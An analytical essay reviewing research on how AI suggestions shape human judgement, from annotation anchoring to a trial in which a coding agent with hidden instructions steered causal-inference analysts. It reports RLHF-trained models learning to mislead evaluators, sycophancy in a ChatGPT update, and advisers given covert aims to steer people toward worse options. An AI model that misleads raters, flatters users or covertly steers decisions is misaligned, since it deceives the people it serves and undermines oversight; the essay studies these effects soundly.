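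The film experiments don't meet it either. The payment rule was clear, but participants had to estimate the AI's accuracy themselves. Under that rule, answering is better than declining whenever the chance of being right is above one half. Someone who thinks the AI is right seven times in ten expects to gain 4 cents by copying it. Participants with no money at stake lost nothing by answering wrongly, so declining had no financial advantage, whatever they believed about the AI's accuracy. The fall from 44% to 3% comes from an experiment with no money at stake.

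It was also reasonable for participants to rate the AI highly. Marcoccia and colleagues put the same questions to three better-known models in July 2026. All three failed on Monica's car, but GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave acceptable answers to the other five questions. A participant who copied every answer from either of them would have gained 40 cents. Always copying the AI would have been the most profitable strategy with some models, even though it looks like a collapse of judgement with others, and participants could not tell which kind they had.

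The researchers reply that people normally give advice too little weight, moving only about a third of the way towards it, and that advice normally lowers people's confidence when it conflicts with their own view. Here people copied the advice and became more confident. Both points are strongest for participants who had a view of their own. Many participants had never seen the film, and someone with no memory of a turtle has nothing to weigh against the AI's answer. Since nobody wrote down an answer before seeing the advice, the experiments can't show how many people abandoned a real memory.

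Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" as much when the AI is usually right. If they do, much of the change would be an improvement, because someone who has just been given the right answer has less reason to say "I don't know". The harm would be limited to questions the AI gets wrong, where people would need some cue that it handles the subject badly. An AI could provide that cue by declining to answer, but participants in the film experiments received almost no cues of this kind.

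### Hard to check, or hard to answer?

Every film question has a factual answer, but participants cannot check it on the spot. As in an interpretive task, they can only judge whether the suggestion sounds plausible. The experiments therefore show that people may defer heavily even on questions that leave no room for opinion. This makes it more plausible that difficulty of checking encourages deference in interpretive work, apart from any effect of subjectivity.

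The results don't show that people relied on the AI because its answers were hard to check, since no group received the same questions with an easy way to check them. A direct test would show half of the participants a still from the film next to the AI's suggestion. If the AI suggested that the turtle was grey and people wrote that while looking at a green one, the lack of a check could hardly explain their answers.

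Access to a misleading AI reduced the number of right answers by about a third on the puzzles, which take seconds to check, and by about two-thirds on the film questions. People also consulted the AI on only about half of the puzzles, compared with roughly nine in ten film questions when no money was at stake. Both differences are what one would expect if checkability matters, but they are weak evidence because the experiments differed in many other ways.

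People can't readily check the AI's answers to the film questions, and most can't produce good answers themselves. On the cost-benefit account, either difficulty would make accepting the AI's suggestion more attractive. In interpretive tasks, people can often form their own answers, so the film results may overstate how readily they defer to AI in those tasks.

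## Labelling community conversations, where several readings are reasonable

In a group conversation about the pandemic, a New Yorker praised a place called Phipps for its children's activities and for offering jobs. Someone sorting such remarks by theme might file this one under useful resources or the role of community organisations, or leave it unlabelled. GPT-4 suggested "Employers", a label for speakers who mention a workplace as a factor in their health decisions. Unlike a visual detail in a film, the remark's theme can't be settled by looking again.

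In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) used remarks like this one to measure how much an AI's suggestions shift people's readings of them.

### Two hundred excerpts, five readers each

The remarks came from two series of small-group conversations, one in New York about community resources and vaccine decisions, the other in Boston about problems in marginalised communities. Each series had its own list of labels, 20 for New York and 41 for Boston. Schroeder and colleagues took 200 excerpts from each series and recruited 410 people online, who together made over 7,000 annotations. Most people read about 20 excerpts and could give each one any number of labels, including none.

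For each city, one group worked without AI as a baseline. On the New York excerpts, three more groups saw GPT-4's labels. One saw them in a list headed "Suggested tags", one saw the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI", and one saw them highlighted in colour among the answer options. Another group saw a list from Meta's open model Llama 3.1. On the Boston excerpts, a second group saw GPT-4's list.

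Five people read each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. When no independent answer key exists, researchers often use majority labels like these as ground truth for scoring AI systems. People can disagree a lot and still produce a majority label. When Schroeder and colleagues had larger groups label a few excerpts beforehand, agreement ranged from low to medium, depending on the label.

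### More agreement, more confidence, no time saved

The main measure was the share of GPT-4's labels that the human readers also gave.

| Readers who had to agree | Without AI | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions. Unanimity was most common (38%) when the labels were already highlighted. People rated the suggestions about equally helpful whether or not the heading mentioned AI. Llama's suggestions had a similar effect, although a majority accepted a smaller share of them (65%).

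These figures describe majority labels, which can shift more than individual readers' choices. Suppose each of the five readers has a 40% chance of choosing a certain label, independently of the others. At least three of them will then choose it 32% of the time. If a suggestion raises each reader's chance to 70%, the majority will choose it 84% of the time. A rise of 30 percentage points for each reader therefore makes the label 52 points more likely to become the ground truth.

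The suggestions didn't save any time. People spent an average of 54 seconds on a New York excerpt without AI, 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's labels and 91 with Llama's. The assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions, which may explain the difference. Even so, they don't seem to have accepted labels just to finish faster. The assisted groups also ended up more confident in their answers and more convinced that they understood the community.

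Schroeder and colleagues mixed two comprehension checks into each person's excerpts. People failed 11.6% of these checks overall, with no significant difference between the groups, so the suggestions didn't stop people from following the basic task. But the checks used labels that nearly all earlier readers had agreed on (13 or 14 out of 15 for New York), so someone could pass them and still go along with the AI whenever a label was doubtful.

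### Four excerpts or nineteen

One of the New York labels, "Basing decisions on data", is for speakers who mention weighing data, research or evidence when deciding about the vaccine. The majority gave it to 4 of the 200 excerpts without AI, and to 19 with GPT-4's list in view.

That changes what the conversations appear to show. In the unassisted labels, data was the least common of three personal motives, far behind not wanting to catch the virus (21 excerpts) and getting back to normal (16). In the assisted labels, it tied for second with getting back to normal. A health department reading the assisted results might decide to publish more statistics, which the unassisted results would give it little reason to do.

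It also changes how good GPT-4 appears to be. Researchers commonly score labelling with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises an AI both for labels it adds wrongly and for labels it misses:

F1 = 2 × shared labels / (AI's labels + ground-truth labels)

Schroeder and colleagues report an F1 of 0.36 for this label against the unassisted majority and 0.81 against the assisted one. Those scores are possible only if GPT-4 had suggested the label 18 times. (An appendix gives 12, which can't produce either score.) The rest of the calculation follows:

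| Ground truth | Majority's labels | GPT-4's labels | Shared | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted readers | 4 | 18 | 4 | 8/22 = 0.36 |
| Readers who saw GPT-4's list | 19 | 18 | 15 | 30/37 = 0.81 |

GPT-4's labels are the same in both rows. Its score more than doubled because the readers moved.

Across all 20 labels, GPT-4's average F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the assisted labels served as ground truth. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen Llama's list. The increase varied widely between labels. On "Discussion of post-pandemic future", GPT-4 scored 0.81 both times, so the suggestions had little disagreement to remove. On "Health Education & Support", its score rose from 0.20 to 0.76.

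When a project asks people to review an AI's labels and then reports how often the AI was right, it is testing the AI against labels that the AI influenced. No careful researcher would do this knowingly, but the phrase "reviewed by humans" makes it sound like a safeguard.

### Policy experts and the same model

Crowdworkers with no connection to New York may be unusually easy to sway. In an earlier and much smaller experiment, reported in *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four experts on international policy to label long interviews about AI policy in India, paragraph by paragraph, using a list of 20 topics. Each expert labelled one interview alone and another that already showed GPT-4's labels.

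Choi and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is zero when two sets of labels match no more often than by chance and 100% when they match completely. The experts' agreement with GPT-4 averaged 43.9% when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its labels. GPT-4's apparent precision, the share of its labels that the experts also gave, rose from 44.0% to 71.4%.

Agreement was higher when the experts had the suggestions, for every expert and on every interview, but the increase ranged from 3 points for one expert to 55 for another. With only four experts and four interviews, the average could easily have been different. Choi and colleagues report a very small p-value, but they calculated it using paragraphs as the sample, so it doesn't remove this uncertainty about the experts.

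Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts saved a lot of time with suggestions. Excluding one who was interrupted, their speed rose from 96 words a minute to 225. The expert whose agreement with GPT-4 barely rose had the largest gain in speed, from 87 words a minute to 330. That expert's two interviews may have differed in difficulty, but it seems an expert can work much faster with suggestions without agreeing with them much more.

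### Anchoring, or labels that people had missed?

Choi and colleagues conclude that the experts anchored on GPT-4's labels. They reasonably infer that the suggestions caused the extra agreement, since nothing else changed. But suggestions can also cause agreement by pointing out labels that fit. A tired reader with 20 labels to keep in mind will overlook some that fit, and will recognise them when a list brings them up. Choi and colleagues reject this explanation because the experts agreed with GPT-4 so much less when they worked alone, but that difference would also appear if people working alone miss labels.

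Some of the results favour this kinder reading. The crowdworkers didn't speed up, and they rejected a fair number of suggestions. GPT-4 and Llama also agreed with each other (F1 of 0.62) more than either agreed with the unassisted majority. Both models may have identified themes that hurried readers missed, or they may apply a looser definition of "basing decisions on data" that the readers then adopted. Schroeder and colleagues raise the second possibility.

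What people left out is better evidence of anchoring. Before the labelling, Choi's experts drew up the list of topics. Two of them started from 22 topics proposed by GPT-4 and ended with a joint list of 12, mostly by merging and deleting. The two who started from nothing ended with 27. GPT-4 had not proposed five of the topics in the final list, including policing and surveillance. If the AI's suggestions only served as reminders, that could explain why people add what it mentions, but not why they stop looking for other topics. In *Who's Sense is This?*, a short position paper without data, Cheng and Houben (2026) also worry that an AI's early interpretation may crowd out people's own while these are still vague. However, Choi's comparison is between two pairs of people, and one pair may simply have preferred shorter lists.

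In tasks with an answer key, people accept bad labels as well as good ones. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that they were told an AI had extracted from company reports. Those who viewed AI favourably accepted more of the wrong figures, and people corrected fewer errors when a correction meant extra work. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on AI in education, cites another experiment in which suggested labels lowered annotators' accuracy when the model was wrong. People are unlikely to be stricter about suggestions they can't check.

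An annotator's sensible-sounding reason for accepting a label is weak evidence that they would have chosen it without the AI's suggestion. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice. On some trials, the page secretly showed them the response they had rejected as if they had picked it. They failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and many praised the response they had turned down.

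*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), a paper on automatic text classification, offers a small counterexample. Two annotators first reviewed an AI's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 texts and agreed with 70–80% of them. When they later labelled without seeing the AI's choices, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer. The researchers returned to reviewing AI labels for the next 160 texts. A test with two people and 40 texts is too small to rule out a sizeable effect from seeing the AI's labels, but the decision is understandable, and many labelling projects probably face the same one.

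Neither Schroeder nor Choi planted suggestions that a careful reader should reject, and neither had the labels judged by outsiders who didn't know which labelers had seen the AI's list. So we can't tell how much of the shift was anchoring and how much was improvement. I suspect both contributed.

 

Even if every accepted label was defensible, the number of New Yorkers who seemed to be talking about their employers depended on which model the researchers had used, which is a problem for anyone who uses the labels. GPT-4 gave the label "Employers" to 24 excerpts and Llama gave it to about 16, with 13 in common. The people who saw GPT-4's list matched it closely on this label (0.91), and those who saw Llama's list matched it even more closely (0.96).

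### How the labels return to AI systems

Developers usually reuse a study's labels to test other models and train new ones. If a model's suggestions shaped the labels, a new model that interprets the text as that model did will score higher than one that interprets it as unassisted people do.

The usual quality checks won't catch this. Projects often measure agreement between annotators, but annotators who see the same suggestions will agree more whether or not the suggestions are good. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people working alone made more random errors, while people correcting a machine's labels made more systematic ones. A majority vote cancels out some random errors but keeps an error that most voters took from the same source. Shared suggestions also reduce the variety of readings across a team.

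### Training on human approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements more directly in training. People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and the first model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If people approve wrong answers that look right, training can teach the model to give more answers like them.

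Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on questions about long passages and on programming problems, both of which have answer keys. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage and ten to judge a program. After RLHF, they approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's output, although it was hardly more correct than before. They also approved more of its wrong answers:

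| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Less effort by the evaluators doesn't explain the change, because they used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards. After training, the model was better at inventing evidence and arguing consistently for a wrong answer.

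Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on the explanation for this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the training examples no longer contained the information needed to answer. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward answers only for being plausible, not for being correct. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human evaluations.

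Wen and colleagues defend the design in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the reanalysis. They argue that many developers cut long texts, and that hiding the passage imitates raters who have no time to read it. The second point matters for interpretive work, where raters may have nothing to check an answer against. But a rater with three minutes can still check something, whereas this reward model had no passage to check against. Chandna and colleagues also restored the restrictions with the newer model. It learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original experiment therefore shows that a model can mislead people when it is rewarded by a judge that can't check its answers, but not that ordinary RLHF produces such a model.

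OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a less controlled example from a commercial product, an update that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. Among other changes, the company had begun to reward the model for users' thumbs-up ratings, which it thinks probably made the problem worse. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users in a small trial liked it. The company began to withdraw the update three days later.

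Models can learn sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, from sources other than human approval, and those sources may matter more. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests of sycophancy on three small open models at successive stages of training. Training on preferences increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of it was already present after the models had learned from example responses. Developers often take such examples from existing models, so a new model can learn sycophancy from an older one without anyone rating an answer.

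Where preferences do matter, the ambiguous cases matter most. Wu deliberately reversed some human comparisons before training reward models on them. Reversing 10% at random lowered the standard accuracy score by 0.9 points, a drop few developers would notice. The reward models learned almost nothing when Wu reversed the 30% of comparisons in which the two responses were closest, but they still learned most of what they otherwise would have when Wu reversed the 30% with the clearest winners.

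## Expert analysts, whose choices have two defensible options

Some labellers may have moved toward GPT-4's labels because the labels were good. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin's trial, which Anthropic published in October 2026, ruled out the equivalent explanation, that analysts followed the AI because its option was better, by randomising which of two defensible options the AI favoured. The participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the part of statistics that estimates what an intervention changed. They evaluated a farm programme with an AI coding agent, which writes and runs code on a user's instructions.

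The trial tests what Anthropic calls the usual assumption about such tools, that the agent does the work while the expert still makes the decisions that matter. Usage data seem to support this assumption. For *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic had a model read about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and attribute each decision to the person or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, and 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. But a transcript can't show what the person would have decided if the agent had recommended something else.

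### Four choices and a narrow threshold

The analysts worked for Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative with a voluntary advice service that about 40% of its members had joined. The board had to decide whether to extend the service to all farms or end it. It wanted a productivity gain of about 3–4% but didn't define productivity. According to *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, each of four analytical choices could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to cross the threshold. Some invented figures show how.

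The first choice was between crop yield per hectare and yield per unit of operating cost. Suppose the advisers persuade farms to buy better seed and more fertiliser, which raises yields by 6% and costs by 4%. Productivity then rises by 6% on the first measure and by about 2% on the second. A cooperative short of land might prefer the first measure, while one short of money might prefer the second.

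The second choice was how to compare farms. Enrolment was voluntary, so better-run farms may have been keener to join. One method, levels adjustment, compares enrolled farms' output with other farms' output and corrects for known differences such as size. The other, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group's output changed after the service began. If enrolled farms produced 5% more than the others beforehand for reasons nobody recorded, and 7% more afterwards, levels adjustment gives an estimated effect of about 7% and difference-in-differences gives about 2%. The second method looks safer here, but it assumes that both groups would have changed at the same rate without the service. If many farms had enrolled after an unusually bad harvest, its estimate would wrongly include their natural recovery.

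Analysts also had to decide which farms the assessment covered. The farms that enrolled probably expected to benefit most. If the advice raises yields by 5% on those farms and would raise them by only 1% on the other 60%, the average across all members is 2.6%. The 5% measures how well the service has worked so far, while the 2.6% is closer to what the board could expect from offering it to everyone.

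The last choice was whether to count every farm equally or to weight farms by output. For example, one large farm might produce as much as nine small farms combined. If each small farm gains 5% and the large one gains nothing, the average gain per farm is 4.5%, but the cooperative's total output rises by only 2.5%.

Each analyst chose between two options at each of four points, so 16 analyses were possible. Each submitted an estimate, a confidence interval and a recommendation to extend the service, end it or run it on trial for a year as a compromise.

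### An honest agent with a hidden lean

The analysts spent about an hour working with Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8. For each analyst, five coin flips decided which side the agent would favour, one for each analytical choice and one for the recommendation. The agent received these preferences in hidden instructions. According to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, the instructions also required the agent to stay honest, not to falsify data, and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

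One analyst's agent might therefore have favoured yield per hectare because land is scarce, while another's favoured yield per unit of cost because farmers live on what is left after expenses. Both arguments are sound. The agent influenced the analysts by arguing for only one option and rarely explaining why a competent analyst might choose the other. The analysts could ask for that explanation, but none of them knew or guessed that the agent had been assigned an option to favour.

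### What the coin flips changed

Herdağdelen and colleagues registered four quantities to estimate:

| Outcome | Effect of the agent's lean | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Which option analysts chose, over the four analytical choices | +72 points | below 0.001 |
| Which policy they recommended | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicted with their own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |
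| Switching away from a side they had already taken | +53 points | below 0.001 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the lean had no effect.

On the analytical choices, the analysts chose the option the agent leaned toward 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Roughly 86% chose a given option when the agent leaned toward it and 14% when the agent leaned toward the other, a gap of 72 percentage points. If nobody chose an option merely to defy the agent, the coin flip that set the agent's lean determined about 72 of every 100 choices. In the other 28, the analyst would have chosen the same option whichever way the agent leaned.

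The sample of fifty people is small but large enough to establish an effect of this size. At worst, every analyst either always followed the agent or never did, so one person's four choices provide no more information than a single choice. Even then, by a rough calculation, the margin of error would be about 19 points either way.

The switching result concerns analysts who had already taken a side. When the agent favoured the other side, 60% of them switched to it. The 53-point effect implies that only about 7% switched when the agent agreed with them. The comparison is fair because the coin flip didn't depend on the analyst's view. But it probably rests on far fewer cases, since the agent gave its view first on 77% of the decisions. Analysts may also have counted as taking a side after only a passing remark about which method they would probably use.

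The other two results are much less certain. Each analyst made one recommendation, so the trial had 50 recommendations to compare, rather than 200 analytical choices. If the agent's lean had no effect on recommendations, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed about 7 times in 100. For recommendations that conflicted with the analyst's own estimate, such as ending a service after estimating a 6% gain, the figure is 11 in 100. Neither result meets the usual standard of 5 in 100. Either could reflect no effect or a fairly large one that the trial was too small to confirm.

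The board's threshold tied the recommendation to the estimate, so the agent hardly needed to influence the recommendation directly. An analyst whose four choices produced a 6% gain had good reason to recommend extending the service, whatever the agent advised on that question. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips behind the four analytical choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This result needs repeating with more people, but it fits how the task worked. An analyst could reject the agent's advice on the final question and still reach the conclusion that its earlier advice had made likely.

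The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun, which weakens the protection registration gives against adjusting hypotheses or methods to fit the data. This is not a serious concern for the main result, because a 72-point effect is hard to produce by choosing a favourable analysis. The two effects that might have tempted someone to do so remained statistically unclear.

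### Who followed the agent, and what it favours by default

According to 新智元, 65% of the analysts had a postgraduate degree or at least six years of experience, and 90% rated themselves as proficient or expert. Just under a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. All the analysts had passed a test of causal inference, but they were new to farming.

Experience, education, self-rated skill and trust in AI didn't reliably reduce the agent's influence on analysts, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report on the trial. But the trial had only 50 people, and nearly all of them followed the agent most of the time, so it could have missed a moderate difference between beginners and veterans.

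Expertise did seem to matter in a smaller study where solutions could be invalid. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while using an AI agent to complete a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, but finished less of it. The two results are compatible because an expert may find the fault in a bad calculation by scrutinising it, but will find no fault in "yield per hectare", which is a good measure of productivity.

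The farm trial used only one task, with synthetic data, and its agent had explicit instructions to take a side. An ordinary agent may influence analysts less, but it isn't neutral. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned lean, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

In the trial, coin flips spread the analysts across all the options. In ordinary use, the agent's defaults would push most of them toward the same ones. If analysts followed those defaults as often as they followed the assigned leans, and the four choices were independent, about 55% of them (0.86⁴) would produce the same one of the 16 possible analyses. A board that commissioned three separate evaluations could easily mistake their agreement for strong evidence about the service, when it came partly from the agent's defaults. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of this kind of false consensus.

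### How the analysts explained their choices

After the task, the analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately. When they justified those decisions, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half (52%) rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as the other analysts.

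Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. That seems right, because an auditor with only these written justifications would find little sign of the agent, although it had changed most of the choices. Many organisations ask staff to disclose their use of AI, but a truthful answer such as "I used it to write the code" would not reveal this kind of influence.

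The figures are weaker evidence that the analysts were deceiving themselves. People justifying a method normally give reasons for it without saying where the reasons came from. Someone who learned difference-in-differences from a textbook wouldn't usually mention the textbook. Some of the agent's arguments were also probably standard ones that a trained analyst might have given without help. The near-verbatim passages are harder to explain that way. One could find out how much of the 77% reflects the agent's influence by counting how often analysts gave the same arguments when their agent had favoured the opposite option.

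The claim of ownership is also less mistaken than it looks. The analysts rated the recommendation, and the lean had only a small and uncertain direct effect on it. Many of them did decide for themselves what to recommend, given their estimate, though they may not have thought about how much the agent had shaped that estimate. Also, 48% of the analysts didn't rate the recommendation as more their own.

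People's satisfaction with an adviser is also a poor sign of its influence. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave some AI advisers a hidden aim of steering people toward a worse option. The 233 participants faced everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a close friend. The steering increased preference for worse options by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and up to 20 in the emotional ones. Between 76% and 87% of participants still called those advisers helpful, compared with 87% to 98% for a neutral adviser. Unlike the farm analysts, these people had a better option, so following the adviser to a worse one was a mistake by the experiment's standard.

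### Persuasion or going along

The agent put its arguments on the screen, where the analysts could read and question them. Alex Imas of Google DeepMind, whom 新智元 quotes, therefore went too far when he compared the farm result to subliminal manipulation.

But many analysts may have gone along with the agent without weighing its argument. On 39% of the decisions, they neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. They may have had no preference, so accepting its recommendation was an easy way to decide. This may even have been sensible, because the analysts were unfamiliar with farming and could reasonably assume that the agent had some basis for recommending one measure of productivity over another. Like the people who asked an AI about films, they had no way of knowing that its recommendation was worth little.

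As with any randomised lean, the 86% can't show whether analysts were persuaded by the agent or just went along with it. The repeated arguments don't settle this either, because a persuaded analyst would repeat an argument they found convincing, and one who had gone along would need something to write in the box and could reuse the agent's argument.

Even if every analyst listened carefully and changed their mind only when convinced, the agent would still have decided much of the analysis by saying nothing about the other option. The analysts might have had good reasons for changing their minds, but few people would consider the process fair when the agent argued for only one option.

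A larger experiment could add two groups. In one, the agent would state its preference without giving reasons. If analysts followed it nearly as often as when it gave reasons, the arguments would have contributed little. In the other, the agent would present the best case for both options and then say which it preferred. Any remaining effect of its preference would come from the endorsement, since everyone in that group would have heard both sides.

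### The analysts who worked without AI

新智元 reports that the researchers recruited 61 analysts, of whom 11 chose to do the task without AI. According to IT之家, 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it.

In whole numbers, 6 of the 11 analyses done without the agent were flawed, compared with 3 of the 50 done with it. A difference this large is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't show that the agent prevented the flaws. The 11 analysts chose not to use it, and they may have differed from the others in ways that affect the quality of their work. For example, they may have been less practised with current statistical software. Or the most careful analysts may have preferred to work alone, in which case the comparison would understate the agent's benefit. Only randomly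 assigning analysts to work with or without the agent could settle this.

The agent may well have helped, since coding agents are good at writing code that runs correctly. That would be consistent with the trial's other results, because the same agent could make an analyst's work more accurate and also determine what it measured. Analysts may even find the agent's other suggestions more persuasive because its code is reliable, though the trial didn't test this.

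### Whether a reviewer would notice

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that a second expert would catch what the first had accepted too easily. In the study, AI agents analysed a large dataset on each of four questions that researchers disagree about, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state and whether coffee affects health. Agents working on the same question had the same data and the same instruction to analyse it rigorously, and differed only in a short paragraph telling them what they believed. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and then chose one to report. For each question, 20 agents were given one belief and 20 the opposing belief, which produced 160 reports in total.

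The agents' results tended to match their beliefs. On immigration, the gap between the results of pro- and anti-immigration agents was 72% as wide as the gap between researchers with those views in an earlier study, in which 42 human teams analysed the same data. The agents' results were nearly identical in the first round and diverged as the agents chose what to try next. For instance, two agents found much the same negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent treated it as consistent evidence, while the pro-immigration agent treated other differences between countries as a possible cause and adjusted for them. A competent researcher might respond either way. When Miao and colleagues scrambled the data so that immigration had no real connection with attitudes to welfare, the gap shrank by more than half but did not disappear.

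Another AI then reviewed a summary of each analysis and found no major methodological error in 86% of them. Analyses by agents with opposite beliefs passed at similar rates. The researchers also had three people with PhD-level training in statistics review each of 40 summaries, without telling them that an AI had done the work or what its beliefs were. At least two of the three reviewers passed 31 of the 40 analyses (78%).

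Miao and colleagues take this to mean that the opposing conclusions came from sound analyses. The human reviews support that less well than the 78% figure implies, because the reviewers often disagreed. On average, each reviewer passed 69% of the analyses. Their agreement score (0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect) implies that any two of them gave the same verdict about 60% of the time, compared with about 57% if each had passed 69% of the analyses at random. Some of the analyses may therefore have had flaws that one reviewer noticed and two missed. This suggests that experts reading a summary may struggle to identify bad analyses, let alone one-sided ones.

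The reviewers also only had to say whether an error was serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. They saw about as much detail as a published paper normally gives, and they couldn't see the other 99 models. A reviewer asked the same question about the farm analyses could correctly pass both yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost without learning that a coin flip had decided between them. Nobody has run that test. Miao's agents worked alone, and the reports I have described on the farm trial don't include a review of its judgement calls by outside experts.

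Miao and colleagues propose judging a finding partly by where it falls among the results of other reasonable analyses. They have AI agents run many plausible analyses of the same data and calculate an m-value, the probability that an analysis would produce a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. A low m-value means that most other plausible analyses lead to a weaker claim. Among the human analyses of immigration, 13.5% fell in the most extreme 5% of the range, nearly three times the share expected if the teams had picked their analyses from that range at random.

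For the farm programme, the same approach would show the board how the estimated gain varied across the 16 possible analyses, but this depends on the agents exploring as widely as people would. Unless someone made it vary its choices, an agent that picks the same options in 91% of runs could produce a very narrow range, which would make a sound but unusual human analysis look extreme.

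## Fetal heart traces and mammograms, where the right reading is known late or never

No later event can show the farm board that yield per hectare was the right measure of productivity. A midwife who reads a baby's heart trace during labour is also interpreting ambiguous evidence, but a blood test at birth soon shows whether the baby was short of oxygen. A radiologist who sees nothing suspicious on a mammogram, a breast X-ray, may learn two years later that the woman has cancer. Researchers can use such results to score decisions that nobody could check at the time.

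### Why trained readers disagree

A fetal heart trace, or cardiotocograph, records the baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions. Clinicians judge it by eye, using guidelines that differ. In *Large-scale analysis of interobserver agreement and reliability in cardiotocography interpretation during labor*, Ben M’Barek, Ben M’Barek and colleagues (2024) asked 120 midwives and doctors to predict from traces whether the baby's cord blood would have a pH below 7.15, a sign of oxygen shortage. Half of the 100 babies were below that level, so guessing would have scored 50%. The clinicians scored 58%, and those with more than eight years of experience did no better than beginners. On traces from babies with a pH between 7.05 and 7.13, the clinicians scored 44%.

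The most common answers among midwives, among residents and among obstetricians nevertheless matched on about 82% of the traces. Agreement between trained people is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

The blood test also doesn't show whether a clinician was right to order a caesarean, because nobody sees how the birth would have gone without one.

British screening programmes have two people read each mammogram. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) covers two London centres. At one of them, the readers disagreed about only 3.9% of women, but most mammograms look normal to both readers. When at least one reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests, the other disagreed roughly half the time.

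A later diagnosis doesn't always show who was right, because the cancer may not have been visible at the time. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked back at the mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, and saw signs of cancer in only 31%. In a smaller review, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026), radiologists judged that 17% of 46 such cancers had been missed, 41% had not been visible, and 42% had left faint signs that a reasonable reader might have dismissed.

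### Heart traces with and without an AI

A later experiment, *Randomised study of human machine collaboration for cardiotocography interpretation during labour* (Ben M'Barek, Ben M'Barek and colleagues, 2026), had 211 clinicians from 23 countries make the same prediction. They saw the last 45 minutes of each trace and a few facts such as the baby's weight. On two-thirds of the traces, chosen at random for each clinician, they also saw an AI's estimate of the risk, from 0 to 100%, and the features of the trace it was based on. The correct answer again came from the cord blood, and clinicians learned after every trace whether they had been right.

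| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| All predictions that were correct | 54.0% | 61.4% |
| Low-pH babies correctly identified | 49.3% | 61.7% |
| Other babies correctly identified | 58.7% | 61.2% |
| Correct when the AI was right (implied) | 59% | 71% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong (implied) | 42% | 38% |

The last two rows follow from how often clinicians disagreed with the AI and how often it was right when they did. (The paper gives disagreement rates of 41.0% with the AI and 31.6% without it, but its overall average of 34.6% is possible only if the two are the other way round.)

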